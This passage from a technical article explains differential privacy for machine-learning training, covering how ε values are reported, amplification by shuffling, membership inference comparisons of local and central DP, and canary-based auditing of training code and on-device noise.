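Published values of ε also apply to different units of data. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a Spanish keyboard model that Google trained with ε = 8.9 for all the data on one device. Apple has collected usage data with ε between 2 and 16 for what one user contributes in a day.

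For DP-SGD, ε usually bounds the effect of adding or removing one unit, while local DP uses a stricter definition that bounds the effect of replacing one unit with another. DP-SGD with ε = 8 may therefore guarantee only ε = 16 under replacement.

Two values of ε can be compared only if the developers state all the facts in this table, which is adapted from a checklist by Ponomareva and colleagues.

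| What to state | Example for DP-SGD | Example for privatised records |
|---|---|---|
| Whom users must trust | The company that trains the model | Whoever wrote the software on the device |
| What the guarantee covers | Every noisy update and the final model | Each upload and anything computed from it |
| Privacy unit | Everything one user contributed | One photo |
| Neighbouring datasets | One user added or removed | One photo replaced with another |
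| ε and δ | For the final run and for tuning | Per photo and in total per user |
| Method of calculation | Rényi accounting | Laplace noise, with the clipping limits |
| Assumptions | The program draws random batches | Each user sends at most one photo |
| Uses of private data without DP | Building the tokenizer | Choosing the clipping limits |

If the program does not meet an assumption, such as random sampling of batches, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend also reporting an ε that does not rely on amplification. They also ask developers to publish the code where possible.

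### What shuffling adds to a local guarantee

A local guarantee assumes that the attacker sees each noisy record and knows who sent it. An attacker who sees the records in random order, or sees only a model trained on them, has a harder task, so the local guarantee becomes a stronger central one. This effect is called amplification by shuffling.

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) explains why shuffling strengthens a local privacy guarantee by counting the reports that could pass for Alice's. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's record and wants to find out whether Alice's is x or x′. Under a local guarantee of ε₀, any other user's device could also have produced Alice's report, with a probability at most exp(ε₀) times smaller. Each of the other reports can therefore be treated, with probability exp(−ε₀), as a "clone" that is equally likely to look as if it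 came from x or from x′. With 400,000 users and ε₀ = 5, there are about 2,700 clones. The number that look like x typically varies by about 26 through chance, while Alice's report changes it by at most one.

For n users who send one record each, they prove that the shuffled records satisfy central DP with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (exp(ε₀) − 1)/(exp(ε₀) + 1) · (8√(exp(ε₀) · ln(4/δ)/n) + 8 exp(ε₀)/n)),

provided that ε₀ ≤ ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))).

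Reshetova and colleagues apply a result of this kind to their half-circle experiment, which used 400,000 points and Laplace noise with a stated local ε of 5. They report a central ε of 0.353 at δ = 10⁻⁶, using a tighter bound from *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022). An erratum reports an error in the proof of that bound. The bound is now proved only for certain mechanisms, including randomised response, and the erratum does not name Laplace noise among them. Feldman and colleagues still expect the general result to be true.

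The 2020 theorem covers every local mechanism with δ = 0 and gives a central ε of 0.47 for the same experiment. The half-circle is wider than Reshetova and colleagues assumed, so the local ε is about 6, which raises the central ε to about 0.70. This is still a strong guarantee, but its ε is twice the published value.

The conversion does not work for the Gaussian experiments. If the local mechanism has its own δ₀, the central δ grows by roughly n · δ₀. With δ₀ = 10⁻⁴ and 400,000 users, this comes to 40, and a δ above 1 provides no privacy guarantee.

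The theorem's condition also fails for the image experiments. With 60,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, it requires a local ε₀ of at most 5.6, but the lowest value used was 25. Meeting the condition at ε₀ = 25 would take about 17 trillion records. A better proof would probably not help, because Feldman and colleagues give numerical evidence that amplification disappears when ε₀ is this large. The expected number of clones among 60,000 records is less than one millionth, so there is almost certainly no clone to conceal Alice's report.

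Even where the theorem applies, the stronger central guarantee depends on what the attacker sees. Reshetova and colleagues did not use a shuffler, but they argue that the order of the records does not affect the trained model because training draws them at random. The central guarantee therefore holds against someone who sees only the model. A server that knows who sent each record can still learn as much as the local ε allows.

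A separate shuffling service can make the central guarantee also cover what the server sees. It collects encrypted reports that only the server can decrypt, removes the senders' identities and passes the reports on in random order. This works only if the service does not collude with the server and the reports contain no other clues to who sent them.

With enough users, a local ε of 8 can therefore be a much stronger guarantee than ε = 8 from DP-SGD, even against someone who sees only the model. If a million users each send one record with Laplace noise at ε = 8, the 2020 theorem gives the model a central ε of about 1.05 at δ = 10⁻⁷. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) describes several methods of bounding this quantity. The resulting figure depends on the method, so developers should name the theorem behind any value they publish.

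### Attacking models protected in both ways

*Comparing local and central differential privacy using membership inference attacks*, by Bernau, Robl and colleagues, compares the methods by attacking the resulting models, though these were classifiers, not generative models. One classifier predicted a hospital patient's procedure from more than 6,000 yes/no features, one predicted a shopper's customer group from 600 products, and one recognised faces. The researchers trained each classifier with DP-SGD or a private version of Adam, and also in the ordinary way on records privatised with randomised response for yes/no features and Laplace noise for pixels.

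They then ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker had the complete model and knew half the training records. The attacker used these and some records outside the training data to learn how the model's errors and gradients differ between the two groups. The score is the attack's average precision, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

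The table shows the ε at which the attack did no better than guessing. The central ranges cover versions of each task with different numbers of categories.

| Data | Total local ε | Central ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Shopping | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Faces | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

The local totals are so large partly because they add up over all the features, as if the attacker had to distinguish two patients who differ in every one. The figure for faces is hard to interpret because the noise was set to hide differences in at most 250 of a photo's 62,500 pixels.

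At equal measured leakage, neither method was consistently more accurate. When the attack on the hospital classifiers did no better than guessing, the classifiers had lost about two thirds of their accuracy above chance under both methods. For faces, the loss was about two thirds with central noise and 91% with local noise. On the shopping data, the two methods were similar overall, but local noise did better on the versions with 10 or 20 customer groups. Local noise also did better on an artificial shopping dataset whose test records followed a different pattern from the training records.

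Bernau and colleagues conclude that developers should consider local DP despite its large ε. However, their experiments put DP-SGD at a disadvantage because they trained on at most 10,000 records in batches of 128 or fewer, and DP-SGD does poorly with small batches. A company with millions of users could get much better results from DP-SGD. The attacker also saw only the trained model, not the noisy records, so the experiments do not test protection from the server, which is the main reason to add noise on devices.

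### What a local ε of 25 to 200 protects

The formal privacy bound rules out almost nothing at ε = 25, the lowest value in the local image experiments. It allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 72 billion, which could turn a one-in-a-billion suspicion into 98.6% certainty. At ε = 196, the factor is about 10⁸⁵.

The noise can still hide small details, but not large differences. Suppose an attacker sees a 28 × 28 picture with Laplace noise of scale 8, which gives ε = 196, and knows that the original is one of two candidates. The attacker's best test is to choose the candidate that makes the noisy picture more probable. If one candidate is all black and the other all white, the test is right about 99.96% of the time. If they differ from black to white in only 100 of the 784 pixels, it is right about 89% of the time, and for 30 pixels about 75%.

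With Gaussian noise at ε = 35 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the attacker would be right about 83% of the time in the 100-pixel case. The two settings offer similar protection in this test, although one ε is more than five times the other. Even comparing two local ε values can be misleading if they come from different mechanisms.

In Reshetova and colleagues' tests, the two denoising methods that failed to recover the digits at these settings were general methods, not designed to attack this data. One was a wavelet transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns and discards the weak ones. The researchers tuned it using the original pictures, which a real attacker would not have. The other was Noise2Void, a neural network they trained on all the noisy pictures.

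An attacker could instead train a model on public handwriting and search for the digit most likely to have produced the noisy picture, or compare the picture with a list of likely originals. If a denoiser fails to recover the digit, that is little evidence that either of these attacks would fail.

Better evidence exists for large values of ε in central training. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model that memorised significantly less even at ε = 10⁹. In another study, attackers extracted training text 15 times less often at ε = 320. Such attackers have to reconstruct a whole example from limited information, whereas worst-case attackers, who already know every other record, can do almost as well as the formal bound allows.

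These results do not apply to noisy records. An attacker on a DP-SGD model sees the combined effect of many examples, while a server that collects privatised photos receives each one separately. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an ε above 10 insufficient evidence of anonymity on its own, even for DP-SGD. They suggest additional measures, such as testing the model with attacks or removing sensitive data before training.

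### Auditing a training program

An audit uses attacks to measure how much a training program leaks. The basic version works as follows:

1. Create a distinctive test record, called a canary, such as a sentence with a random number in it.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it, with the same settings.
3. Give each model a score that should be higher if it has seen the canary. For a language model, this can be the probability it assigns to the sentence. For a diffusion model, it can be how accurately the model removes noise from a test image.
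4. Guess that the canary was present whenever the score is above a threshold chosen on separate models.

If training is (ε, δ)-DP, the true-positive rate can be at most exp(ε) times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Therefore

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attack detects the canary in 400 of the models that saw it and wrongly reports it in 20 of the others. If we ignore δ, the formula gives ln(0.4/0.02) ≈ 3.0. After allowing for chance, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.5, which would contradict a developer's claim that ε = 1.

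The number of models limits what an audit can detect. Even a perfect attack on 1,000 models of each kind shows only that ε is at least 5.6, because the true false-positive rate might be a few in a thousand. The auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind to refute a claim of ε = 8.

Newer auditing methods need only one training run. The auditor might create 1,000 canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor takes the 100 canaries with the clearest scores and guesses whether each was included. If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1), the same limit as for randomised response. If 95 of the 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2. To test a per-user guarantee, the auditor has to make each canary an invented user with as many records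 as the program allows.

The result also depends on how much the auditor can see. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the measured leakage is close to the calculated ε when the attacker sees every update, but usually much lower when the attacker sees only the final model's predictions. An auditor looking for programming errors should therefore use the strongest attack available. A weaker, more realistic attack is better for estimating the risk from customers who can only query the model.

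### Finding faulty code

An audit can detect errors in DP-SGD code even when no one knows where they are. For example, Annamalai and colleagues' attacks on training with carelessly shuffled data revealed an ε at least ten times the nominal one.

Many errors show up in a single training step, which takes much less compute to repeat than a full run. Suppose the noise multiplier should be 4 and every example takes part in the step, so that ε is about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but a mistake in the code that splits the batch makes the noise ten times too small. The auditor inserts a canary whose gradient reaches the clipping limit, then measures the noisy sum of gradients along the direction of the canary's gradient. The canary shifts this measurement by 2.5 standard deviations, instead of the 0.25 expected with the correct noise. After running the step 10,000 times with the canary and 10,000 times without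 it, the auditor can show that ε is at least 4.1.

A program that passes an audit may still have a serious error. An audit gives a lower bound on ε, while a proof gives an upper bound, and the true value can lie anywhere between them. The audit's canary may not trigger the faulty part of the program, for example if the error affects only very long messages. A better attack may also succeed later.

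Ponomareva and colleagues cite an argument that clipping alone can defeat many current membership inference attacks. A program that clips gradients but adds no noise could therefore pass an ordinary attack test while having no DP guarantee.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend auditing synthetic data before anyone uses or shares it, as a complement to the privacy proof. The auditor can add canaries to the private dataset and check whether the synthetic records reveal which canaries it contained.

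### Auditing the noise on a device

Noise on a device is easier to test, because the auditor doesn't have to train anything. The auditor can run the app's privacy code many times on two very different records, such as a black photo and a white one, and apply the same formula to the outputs. With a billion runs on each record, the auditor could detect an ε of up to about 19. Refuting a claim of ε = 25 would take more than 250 billion runs on each, even with a perfect attack.

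When ε is large, measuring the noise directly is more practical. With 10,000 samples of Laplace noise, the auditor can estimate its scale to within about 1%, then calculate ε from the scale and the clipping limits. The auditor can submit extreme inputs to check whether the app enforces those limits, and interrupt an upload to check that it resends the stored noisy record. The auditor can also monitor network traffic for unprotected copies or identifying details.

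These tests cover only the version of the app that the auditor ran, and an update can change the app. They also cannot show that the noise is unpredictable. If the app generates its noise from a starting number that the company knows, the noise can pass every statistical test even though the company can recreate it and subtract it from each record. To rule this out, someone has to inspect the source code and confirm that users' devices run the same code.
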